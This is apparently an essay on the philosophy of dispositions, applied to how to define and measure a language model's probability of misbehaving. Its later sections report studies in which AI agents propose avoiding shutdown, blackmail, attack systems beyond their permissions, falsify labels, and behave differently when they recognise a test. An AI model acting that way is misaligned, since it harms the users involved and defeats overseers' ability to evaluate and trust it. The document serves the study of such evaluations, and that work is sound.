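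Vetter needs the word "easily" because bricks and steel bridges can break too. Like Manley and Wasserman, she explains it by the proportion of cases in which the thing breaks, but she counts a wider set of cases. She keeps the thing's intrinsic make-up the same in every case and varies its surroundings as much as possible. In many of these cases a glass stands safely at the back of a shelf, so even a very fragile glass breaks in only a small share of them. A word like "breakable" requires less, since a thing is breakable if it breaks in even one case.

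This account comes closest to describing fragility without a context, because its definition doesn't mention a blow or a fall. But Vetter still has to take the proportion over some set of cases, and that set is now larger. We have to weigh not only different drops against each other, but also the cases where someone drops the glass against those where it stays on the shelf.

### Two glasses

Suppose that glass A breaks in every drop from above one metre and in no other drop. Glass B breaks in half of all drops, whatever the height. To find out which is more fragile, we need to decide how much each height counts. If p(h) is the chance that a glass breaks in a drop from height h, and w(h) is the weight we give to that height, with all the weights adding up to 1, then:

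share of drops in which the glass breaks = the sum of w(h) × p(h) over all the heights.

For B this is always 50%, because p(h) is 1/2 at every height. For A it depends entirely on the weights. If we spread the drops evenly from the floor to H metres, where H is more than 1, A breaks in (H − 1)/H of them.

| How we spread the drops | Glass A breaks in | Glass B breaks in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly by height, from 0 to 1.5 m | 33% | 50% |
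| Evenly by height, from 0 to 4 m | 75% | 50% |
| Evenly by speed of impact, from 0 to 4 m | 50% | 50% |

So B is more fragile if the drops go up to 1.5 metres, and A is more fragile if they go up to 4 metres, even though neither glass has changed. Someone who wants a glass for a kitchen with worktops 90 centimetres high should choose A, which would survive every fall from that height, while someone who stacks glasses on high warehouse shelves should choose B.

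The last row of the table uses the same heights as the row above it. Without air resistance, a glass's landing speed is proportional to the square root of the height, so a glass dropped from one metre lands half as fast as one dropped from four. If we spread the drops evenly by speed, half of them are too slow to break A. As with the square and the principle of indifference, the answer depends on which quantity we spread evenly.

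We can't avoid choosing weights by counting cases, since there are infinitely many heights. We can pair off the heights between 0 and 1 metre with those between 1 and 4 metres and have none left over, so in the mathematical sense there are equally many of each. Manley and Wasserman discuss a similar example, a line from 1 to 100 metres, where most of us feel that fewer points lie between 1 and 2 than between 2 and 100. Length gives us a natural way to compare the two stretches. Manley and Wasserman suggest that physics might supply something comparable for dispositions in general, or that we could weight the cases by their objective probabilities, but they are doubtful about both. To use objective probabilities for the glasses, we would need to know how likely a drop from each height is. That likelihood differs between a kitchen and a warehouse, so we would have to choose a reference class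 first.

Vetter prefers to pick a finite set of cases with as much variety as possible. To show why variety matters, she compares two people, Ann and Betty. Ann loses her temper whenever someone shouts at her and never otherwise. Betty sometimes loses hers when people shout, stare, politely ask her to wait, or fail to serve the dessert she wanted. Even if both get angry in about the same proportion of cases, Vetter thinks we would call Betty more irascible because her anger is harder to avoid.

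That is probably how most of us would use the word. But Ann would be the worse colleague in an office where people shout all day and nobody serves dessert. Vetter accepts that several sets of cases may be equally good and says this is harmless if they lead to the same judgments wherever we have firm intuitions. For the two glasses they lead to different judgments, although I doubt many people have a firm intuition about which is more fragile before they know where the glasses will be.

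Some comparisons hold under every weighting. Suppose a third glass breaks in every drop from above half a metre. It breaks whenever A would, and also in drops from between half a metre and one metre. However we weight the heights, it breaks in at least as large a share of drops as A. Perhaps this is why "champagne glasses are more fragile than bricks" sounds true without any mention of a context. If champagne glasses break in nearly every accident that would break a brick, and in many others, they will count as more fragile under almost any reasonable weighting.

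### Intrinsic, untested and constant

People who think that fragility belongs to the glass itself may have any of the following claims in mind:

- *Intrinsic*: the disposition depends only on what the glass is like in itself, so an exact duplicate under the same laws of nature would also have it.
- *Untested*: the glass has the disposition even if nothing ever happens to it.
- *Constant*: the disposition has the same strength in every context.

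Fragility can be intrinsic to a glass, and the glass can have it while sitting in the cupboard, even if how strong that fragility is depends on the height of the fall. Suppose that glass A's molecular structure determines, for every height, whether it would break. An exact duplicate would then break in the same drops, and all this is true of A even if it never leaves the cupboard. But A's chance of breaking is 0 in a fall from 90 centimetres and 1 in a fall from 110.

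We could graph glass A's chance of breaking against the height of the drop. The whole graph describes the glass, and it stays the same when we carry the glass from a kitchen to a warehouse. No single number from the graph describes the glass in the same way, because to get one we have to choose a height, or choose how to weight the heights and take an average.

An electron has the same electric charge everywhere, even when no other charged particle is near. The force on it depends on its distance from another charge, and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists still treat the electron's charge as independent of context, and describe it by a law that gives the force at each distance. Many philosophers call such a disposition *multi-track*, which means that it pairs many different stimuli with different manifestations.

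A disposition can also have a constant strength. Glass B has a 50% chance of breaking when dropped from any height, though presumably not while it stands on a shelf. Radium's disposition to decay comes closer to being constant in every context. Heating or compressing radium makes no measurable difference to how fast its atoms decay, so physicists can state an atom's probability of decaying within a year without describing its surroundings. They had to discover this by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the fact that a radium atom is disposed to decay, or from the fact that the disposition belongs to the atom.

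### Keys and cities

Many philosophers have assumed that all dispositions are intrinsic. Sydney Shoemaker described a possible exception in 1980. His key is disposed to open his front door, but if he has the lock changed, the key loses this disposition without any change in the key.

One reply is that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and it still is. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that this reply fails, and that there are many extrinsic dispositions. Her examples include weight, visibility, recognisability and vulnerability. An astronaut weighs less on the Moon although her body is the same. A city may be vulnerable to attack because of where the enemy is and what defences stand outside its borders, so an exact duplicate of the city elsewhere could be safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such examples are hard to dismiss and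 concludes that the intrinsic view is false. Vetter agrees, and calls her own assumption that dispositions are intrinsic a useful simplification.

Lewis discussed a similar case, in which Willie is a weakling and a pacifist but has a very large brother who would hurt anyone who bothered Willie. We might call Willie a dangerous man to mess with. Lewis thought that the disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother, because the brother's strength and temper would cause the harm.

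We can also attribute a disposition to a larger system. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, describe a battery, a wire and a socket that together are disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in. The battery is disposed to produce a current and the wire to conduct it, but no part by itself is disposed to light bulbs. We could likewise say that the key and the door together are disposed to open, as Popper attributed a propensity to the die and the throw together.

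This seems right for Willie, whose own body contributes almost nothing. It is less convincing for the city, because the city's walls and roads help explain why it would fall, and people who call it vulnerable mean the city, not a system that includes the enemy's army. McKitrick's examples therefore seem to show that some ordinary words stand for extrinsic dispositions. The examples don't threaten the claim that a thing can have a disposition when untested, since a city can be vulnerable for centuries without anyone attacking it.

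For many of these extrinsic dispositions, we can find a related intrinsic one by making the surroundings part of the stimulus. A general might say that a city is vulnerable this week, which will stop being true when troops arrive to man the forts outside it. Or he might say that the city would fall to an army of ten thousand if those forts were empty. That will still be true after the troops arrive, provided the city itself doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on whether the forts are actually empty.

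## In what sense does a language model have a probability of misbehaving?

Physicists can give a radium atom a probability of decaying because they know which conditions matter and how much. We know the same about a language model. The weights, the full text of the input and the sampling settings together determine a probability for every possible reply. But these probabilities apply only to one complete input, and people usually want to know how likely the model is to misbehave in general.

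### The probability of one reply

Engineers call the pieces of text that a model produces *tokens*. If the input is x and the reply consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_L, then:

P(reply given x) = P(y₁ given x) × P(y₂ given x and y₁) × … × P(y_L given x and all the earlier tokens).

The computer calculates each number on the right as it produces the reply. We get the probability of misbehaviour on this input by deciding which replies count as misbehaviour and adding up their probabilities.

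Suppose that a coding assistant's tests have failed, and the user asks whether they passed. Suppose also that the first token of the reply is "No" with a probability of 90%, "They" with 8% and "Yes" with 2%, and that after "They", the next token is "failed" with 95% and "passed" with 5%. If nothing later in the reply corrects a false start, the probability that the assistant answers falsely is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.05, or 2.4%. In Easwaran's terms, the input is part of the background, so the 2.4% doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to ask the question, and it holds even if nobody ever does.

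A model can give too many different replies for us to add up the probabilities of all the bad ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different replies just ten tokens long. The probability of misbehaving still exists, but we have to estimate it. The obvious way is to run the model many times on the same input and count how often it misbehaves. But if it misbehaves once in ten million runs, we would need about ten million runs to see a single case.

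Statisticians have a shortcut for estimating small probabilities, called *importance sampling*. We alter the model so that misbehaviour becomes common, sample replies from the altered model, then correct for the alteration. If a particular bad reply has a probability of 1% in the altered model and 0.001% in the original, we count each occurrence as a thousandth of an occurrence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the calculations inside the model as it ran, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues altered the weights and, in controlled tests on two small models, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion.

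These probabilities also depend on who or what decides that a reply is bad. Angell and colleagues had another language model score each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted replies that scored 0.75 or more as harmful. A different cut-off would give a different probability for the same model and input.

Someone who wants a true single-case propensity may also object that software usually picks tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. If we count the seed as part of the set-up, the reply has a probability of 0 or 1, just as a coin's result does once we include its speed and spin. (A propensity that belonged to the state of the whole universe would take in the seed too.) But a good generator's output has no connection with the subject of the conversation, so ignoring the seed doesn't group together inputs that an evaluator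 could have told apart. The 2.4% seems to me at least as well founded as the 1/6 for a fair die.

### With the randomness turned off

The most important sampling setting is *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are. At a temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. This favours the more likely tokens when T is below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the coding assistant's probability of a false answer falls from 2.4% to about 0.05%.

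At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the probability of a false answer to any given input is either 0 or 1. The assistant then says "No" every time, and the probability is 0. If the question were worded differently, "Yes" might be the most likely first token, and the probability would be 1.

For a model at temperature zero, Reichenbach's narrowest class consists of runs on exactly this input, and a single run gives us perfect statistics for it. But those statistics only show whether the model misbehaves on this input, and we learn little about the next one. Something similar happened when we added facts about Smith until he was alone in his class.

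A single reply at temperature zero can also miss much of what a model might say. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. They took one reply to each request at temperature zero, then 10,000 at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
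| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts toward the 74% if at least one of 10,000 replies is harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually gives harmful replies. A request with a 0.01% probability of a harmful reply per reply sampled has a 63% chance of being counted. The table shows that for many requests the probability is small but not zero.

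Even at temperature zero, a model doesn't always give the same reply to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then be different.

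*Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that a company sent the same request to one large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, which began to diverge at around the 103rd token. After engineers changed the software so that the order in which it added numbers no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 replies were identical. So on an ordinary server, a complete description of the context would have to include how busy the server was.

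With the randomness on, the probability for one input gives more information about that input, but it may still not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of replying harmfully to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording, the chance was 19%. That was the worst of the 25, so rewording typically has a smaller effect, but a user could easily have typed it.

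### When the model acts through tools

The results of an agent's commands become part of its input, so the probability of a whole run depends on the tools as well as the model. It is the product of the probabilities of everything the model writes and every result the tools return, each given everything before it. The model's weights don't determine the probabilities of the tool results. Angell and colleagues note that a long conversation raises the same issue, since we can't calculate its probability without a model of how the user replies.

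Suppose an agent asks for access to a folder. If the system refuses, the agent bypasses the restriction 10% of the time, and if the system grants access, the agent never misbehaves. The agent will then misbehave in 0.1% of runs in an office where the system refuses 1% of requests, and in 5% of runs in an office where it refuses half of them, even though the agent has the same weights and first instruction in both. Popper said that a die's propensity belongs to the die, the throw and the table together. Similarly, the agent's probability of misbehaving belongs to the model and its environment together.

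OpenAI found that this matters in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and generated the next reply with a newer model. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the signal that rewards a model in training. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

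The likely explanations were that users had started different conversations with the new model, or that the simulated tools and other software differed from the real ones. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of their largest errors, including this one, appeared to come mainly from the simulation. If the simulated environment had been perfect, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

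### Averaging over contexts

Let p(c) be the probability that a model misbehaves in a complete context c. I will call p the model's *response function*. It resembles the graph of a glass's chance of breaking against the height of the drop, except that contexts don't lie along a line. If w(c) is the share of runs that take place in context c, then:

misbehaviour rate = the sum of w(c) × p(c) over all the contexts.

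The shares w(c) depend on who uses the model and for what, so two companies can use the same model and correctly report different rates of misbehavior.

The choice of contexts can also change which of two models misbehaves more often. Suppose some tasks involve a *goal conflict*, where the model can reach its assigned goal only by breaking a rule, and the rest are ordinary. Model A misbehaves in 0.01% of ordinary tasks and 20% of tasks with a goal conflict, while Model B misbehaves in 0.1% and 5%.

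| Share of tasks with a goal conflict | Model A misbehaves in | Model B misbehaves in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| 0.6% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.35% |

A misbehaves more often than B by 15 percentage points in tasks with a conflict, and less often by 0.09 points in ordinary tasks. If q is the share of tasks with a conflict, the two models misbehave equally often when 15q = 0.09(1 − q), which gives a q of about 0.6%. Below that share A misbehaves less often, and above it B does. Which model misbehaves less therefore depends on how common conflicts will be, and we can't find that out by studying the models.

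When 5% of tasks involve a conflict, about 99% of A's misbehaviour happens in those tasks. If conflicts became twice as common, A's overall rate of misbehaviour would almost double. Someone who saw only the two rates might conclude that the model had changed.

Williams and colleagues came close to measuring an average of this kind for a real product. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models, and sampled users' messages at random, so common kinds of conversation counted for more. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But these conversations were still a selected class, because they excluded business customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models, and anyone who had attached a file. The researchers also had to use conversations with the previous model and assume that people would use the next one in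 much the same way.

### How the probability varies between queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how this probability varies between queries. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a reply sampled from the model shows a given behaviour. In our notation, this is p(c) for one query.

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries designed to get instructions out of various versions of Claude. They estimated the elicitation probabilities in three ways. The most direct was to sample many replies and count those with useful information, but this took much more computation. For most of the work they instead calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of an important word in it, which takes only one calculation per query. The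 probability of one exact sentence is a rough substitute, since a model could give the same information in many other words.

Many queries had small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, including some that the model nearly always refused to answer helpfully. A few queries had much higher ones and often accounted for much of the risk. The highest probabilities also rose with the number of queries in a regular way. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the *power law* that Jones and colleagues found, it shrinks by about a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. We would then expect one query in 10,000 to reach about 10⁻⁴·⁵, and one in 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴, or 0.04%.

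This made it possible to forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900. For misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Some missed by much more, since the average error across all the sizes tested was a factor of about 50.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that nobody had asked for, which is closer to what I have been calling a tendency. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer. In one question from Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the assistant could either "create new policies", which counted as seeking power, or analyse the existing ones. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. But Jones and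 colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

One set of elicitation probabilities can give several measures of risk. For example, we can compare two ways the risk could be spread across 1,000 people who each send one query.

| | One dangerous query | Evenly spread risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probabilities | 50% for one query and 0.01% for the other 999 | 0.06% for every query |
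| Average | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Highest | 50% | 0.06% |
| Share of queries above 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Chance of at least one bad reply | 55% | 45% |

Jones and colleagues forecast the last three of these measures. The average is the same in both columns, so an evaluator who reports only the average can't say whether any wording makes the model misbehave half the time.

Their forecasts assume that queries come from the same distribution in the test and after release. So we can use the method to predict what happens when more queries of the same kind arrive, but not what happens when people start asking different things.

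### Distributions chosen for testing

Researchers who estimate the probability of rare outputs over many inputs have to say where the inputs come from. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem in terms of a model and a "formally-specified input distribution". Wu and Hilton set the temperature to zero, so all the randomness came from the inputs, and tried to estimate the probability that a model would output a particular token. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal digits and random Spanish tokens. They could check their estimates because they had run each of three small models on more than four billion inputs from each distribution.

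Importance sampling did best in their tests, but it depends on finding inputs that produce the output in question. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no such input and the estimate falls to zero. An estimate of zero may therefore mean only that the search failed.

No formula describes the inputs that large models receive, so researchers have to construct a distribution of inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw random numbers and use a second language model's vocabulary to turn them into prompts. They then estimate how often a prompt makes the model under test write at enormous length or repeat itself endlessly. Using a different model to make the prompts changed both the distribution and the probabilities. They say their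 figures provide a common basis for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in use. That seems right, and the same would be true of figures from prompts that an evaluator had written by hand.

### Averages and maximums

Tests of capability seem to avoid the choice of weights. Evaluators often define a model's capability as the best performance that any method of *elicitation* can bring out. Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and other help with which the model does best. A model that reliably solves a hard problem with one prompt has the ability, even if it fails with most others. An evaluator who wants the highest value of p(c) doesn't need to know how often each context occurs.

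But the maximum still depends on which contexts we test. In the example of the two models, A's highest rate is 0.01% if we test only ordinary tasks, which is lower than B's, and 20% if we include goal conflicts. Testing more contexts can never lower the maximum. The number of attempts also matters, since a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

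The maximum is almost uninformative unless we limit the contexts. Even a weak model can copy out the solution to a problem if the prompt contains it. Evaluators exclude such prompts, and so decide which contexts count. Misbehaviour can be elicited in a similar way, since nearly any model will produce a falsehood if we tell it to repeat a false sentence word for word. By the same standard, Manley and Wasserman's concrete block would count as fragile, because it would shatter if dropped in one exact way.

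Some elicitation also changes the model's weights. Evaluators may train a model further to see what it can be made to do, which can be a good test of what someone with the weights could achieve. But they are then measuring the response function of a slightly different model.

Jones and colleagues describe two ways that searching for the worst case can mislead. A search may find a prompt so strange that nobody would send it, or it may miss a dangerous prompt because it covered the wrong prompts or ended too soon. If a thorough search finds no bad behaviour, we know that the probability of misbehaviour was low in the contexts tested, but the maximum over all the contexts that users could create might still be close to 100%.

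## How far do measured rates move when the context changes?

Several research teams have changed a model's instructions or tools while keeping its weights fixed, to find out how much its behaviour varies with context. In some experiments, changing a few words made most of the misbehaviour appear or disappear.

### Changing a few words

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, changed only a short passage at the end of the prompt. In that passage, he told the model either to put finishing its task first and keep control of whatever it needed for that, or to be transparent and comply when people overrode it. He used 76 written scenarios that tempt a model to avoid shutdown, escape monitoring, copy itself or deceive people, and collected one reply to each from several versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. A second model judged whether each reply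 proposed or endorsed a strategy such as avoiding shutdown.

Qwen3-30B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, did so in 81.69% of its replies with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. These percentages match 58 and 2 replies out of 71, so five of the 76 scenarios seem to be missing from the calculation, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The 58 replies are harder to interpret because the model had no tools and could only write about what it would do. The prompt had also just encouraged it to protect its ability to act, so some of those replies may simply be obedience.

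In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 979 simulated scenarios in which they could finish a task with a safe tool or a harmful one. The researchers told each agent that both tools would work, described the damage the harmful one would do, and warned the agent not to use it. They then made the safe tool return an error every time, so the agent could keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool. The researchers ran each scenario under six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, shortages of money or resources, and threats to the model itself, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

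The models chose the harmful tool much more often under pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score for choosing it reached 79.0%. When the researchers replaced dangerous-sounding tool names with harmless-sounding ones, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tools' functions and warnings stayed the same. An evaluator trying to predict o4-mini's behavior in a particular company would therefore need to know how that company's programmers name their tools. She would also need to know how often the permitted tools fail, since the benchmark includes only cases in which they do.

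An explicit rule can lower the rate of misbehavior. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced all the tool results, so Astra could not reach any real system. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when its instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI edited the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

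The same rule can change one model's behaviour a lot and another's very little. OpenAI tested four models on simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and many chances to do damage. It ran the tests with and without a written policy on when an agent must ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, mostly because Sol made far fewer unauthorised transactions. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

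### Twelve changes at once

Critics of these experiments say that researchers find misbehaviour because they go looking for it. The best-known of these experiments is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several companies. In Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes turned to blackmail or corporate espionage in simulated companies when they could not otherwise reach their goals. The researchers had deliberately adjusted the scenarios to produce this behaviour, which is a fair way to show that it can happen but makes it hard to find out why.

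Suppose an evaluator writes 50 versions of a scenario in which a company threatens to replace the model, and the true misbehaviour rate is 2% in all of them. She runs each version 20 times and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. By luck alone, there is a 95% chance that the model misbehaved at least twice in that version, a measured rate of 10% or more. If she removes the threat and runs the scenario again, the measured rate will probably drop towards 2%. She may conclude that the threat caused the misbehaviour when it made no difference.

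In *Propensity Inference*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the context independently and at random. Six should matter to a model pursuing its own goals, such as whether its goals conflict with those of the staff, whether the company may replace it, and whether anyone will review its actions. The other six included general instructions, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material.

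At first the models hardly ever misbehaved, so the researchers had to adjust these scenarios too. But they tested each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, so they did not favour the combinations they expected to cause misbehaviour. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

They described the results in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rate of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Their statistical model comes to this:

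odds of misbehaviour = B × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₂.

B is a starting value for one model in one workplace, and each r is the number by which one feature multiplies the odds. A feature with an r of 2 doubles the odds, which raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, 33% to 50%, and 96% to 98%. The change in percentage points therefore depends on the starting rate.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving the model a goal and giving it a conflict with the staff each multiplied misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. Telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, or to consult them when unsure, also had large effects. When a goal or a conflict clearly changed a model's behaviour in a particular workplace, it made misbehaviour more common in 92% of cases. That consistency is some evidence that the effect doesn't come from just a few unusual scenarios. Whether the misbehaviour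 would achieve anything made little difference, which is odd if the models were carefully pursuing an outcome. The researchers warn that a model may not have noticed this feature, since they described it less prominently than the conflicts.

An r of 1.5 looks small beside the earlier results, which we can put on the same scale.

| Model | Change in context | Rates | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
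| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Ending that discourages such strategies replaced by one that encourages them | 2.8% to 81.7% | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Explicit limit on internet use removed | 0.4% to 12.0% | 34 |
| o4-mini | Harmful tools given harmless names | 15.8% to 59.3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval policy removed | 8.0% to 18.8% | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Approval policy removed | 3.0% to 3.4% | 1.1 |

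Part of the reason is that Järviniemi and colleagues averaged over many models and workplaces. More irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and had almost no effect on Google's, which doesn't show in an average over all three. Conflict had much larger effects on some recent Claude models. In a workplace where the assistant has to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, these models almost always sent it when there was no conflict, but often stopped to ask for clarification when there was one. The researchers counted not sending the email as misbehaviour, though they acknowledge that a cautious assistant might well do the same.

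*SchemeArena* (2026), a similar study of scheming by five models, uses the same language model to simulate the tools for every agent in every setting. A difference between two agents therefore can't come from different simulators, although both agents might behave differently with real tools.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. It creates a reference class problem for anyone who uses a test result to predict behaviour after release. For example, a test run in which a model handles a company's email belongs to the class of runs with that task. If the model can tell that the company is invented, the run also belongs to the class of recognised tests, which may be very rare in ordinary use.

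Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Then:

measured rate = a × (rate in recognised runs) + (1 − a) × (rate in unrecognised runs).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If it recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 2% of the others. If it recognises 95%, it misbehaves in 20% of the others. So we may learn little from the measured rate about how often the model misbehaves in tests it doesn't recognise, unless we also know what share it recognises.

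Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran a simulation in which a model had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, although about 34 cases would be expected at the earlier rate. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that someone might be evaluating it in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Because of these mentions and the few days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

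If a model always said so when it recognised a test, recognition in 50.6% of runs could reduce the measured rate to no less than about half the rate in unrecognised runs. That difference is small compared with the gap between 0.17% and 36%. A greater worry is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence that Astra didn't recognise a test than it would be for an older model.

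We might try to solve the problem by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it said the scenario was real. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. So remarks about being tested don't explain why Astra did better there.

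Comparing runs in which a model remarks on being tested with runs in which it doesn't can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a conflict between the model's goals and the staff's made the Claude 4.5 models somewhat more likely to remark on being tested, and also more likely to misbehave. Runs with such remarks therefore include more of these conflicts, so if recognising a test makes a model behave better, a simple comparison will understate that effect. Other features of a scenario could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

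To measure how recognising an evaluation affects a model's behaviour, evaluators have to change that recognition while keeping the scenario the same. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment that did this by altering a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became less common when the reasoning expressed more awareness of evaluation and more common when it expressed less. This is better evidence that recognition changes what a model does, though a passage that researchers add or remove may not have the same effect as a suspicion the model forms by itself.

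Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. In AISI's cybersecurity simulations, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its environment is simulated, the attacks are weak evidence of what it would do on the actual internet. But AISI also knew of earlier incidents in which other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could make the same mistake and attack real systems.

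Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI took its coding tasks from its own employees' past work and had a language model simulate the tools. It then gave a language model judge pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from a mixture of models.

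### Runs, actions and models

A misbehaviour rate also depends on what you count, even when the runs are the same. For example, in the incident at AISI, agents went beyond what a cybersecurity test allowed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 bad runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. If each run used a single model, the counts are as follows:

| What we count | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All seven models |
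| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 (21%) | 1 of 35 (3%) | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| Unsanctioned actions per 100 runs | 40 | 6 | 16 |
| Models with at least one unsanctioned action | | | 2 of 7 (29%) |

The middle row is not a percentage, because one run can contain several actions and the figure could exceed 100. To find the share of all actions that were unsanctioned, we would need the total number of actions the agents took, which AISI's summary doesn't give. If they issued an average of 1,000 commands per run, for instance, the 19 unsanctioned actions would be about 0.016% of the total. A newspaper could then accurately report the same incident as 8%, 29% or 0.016%.

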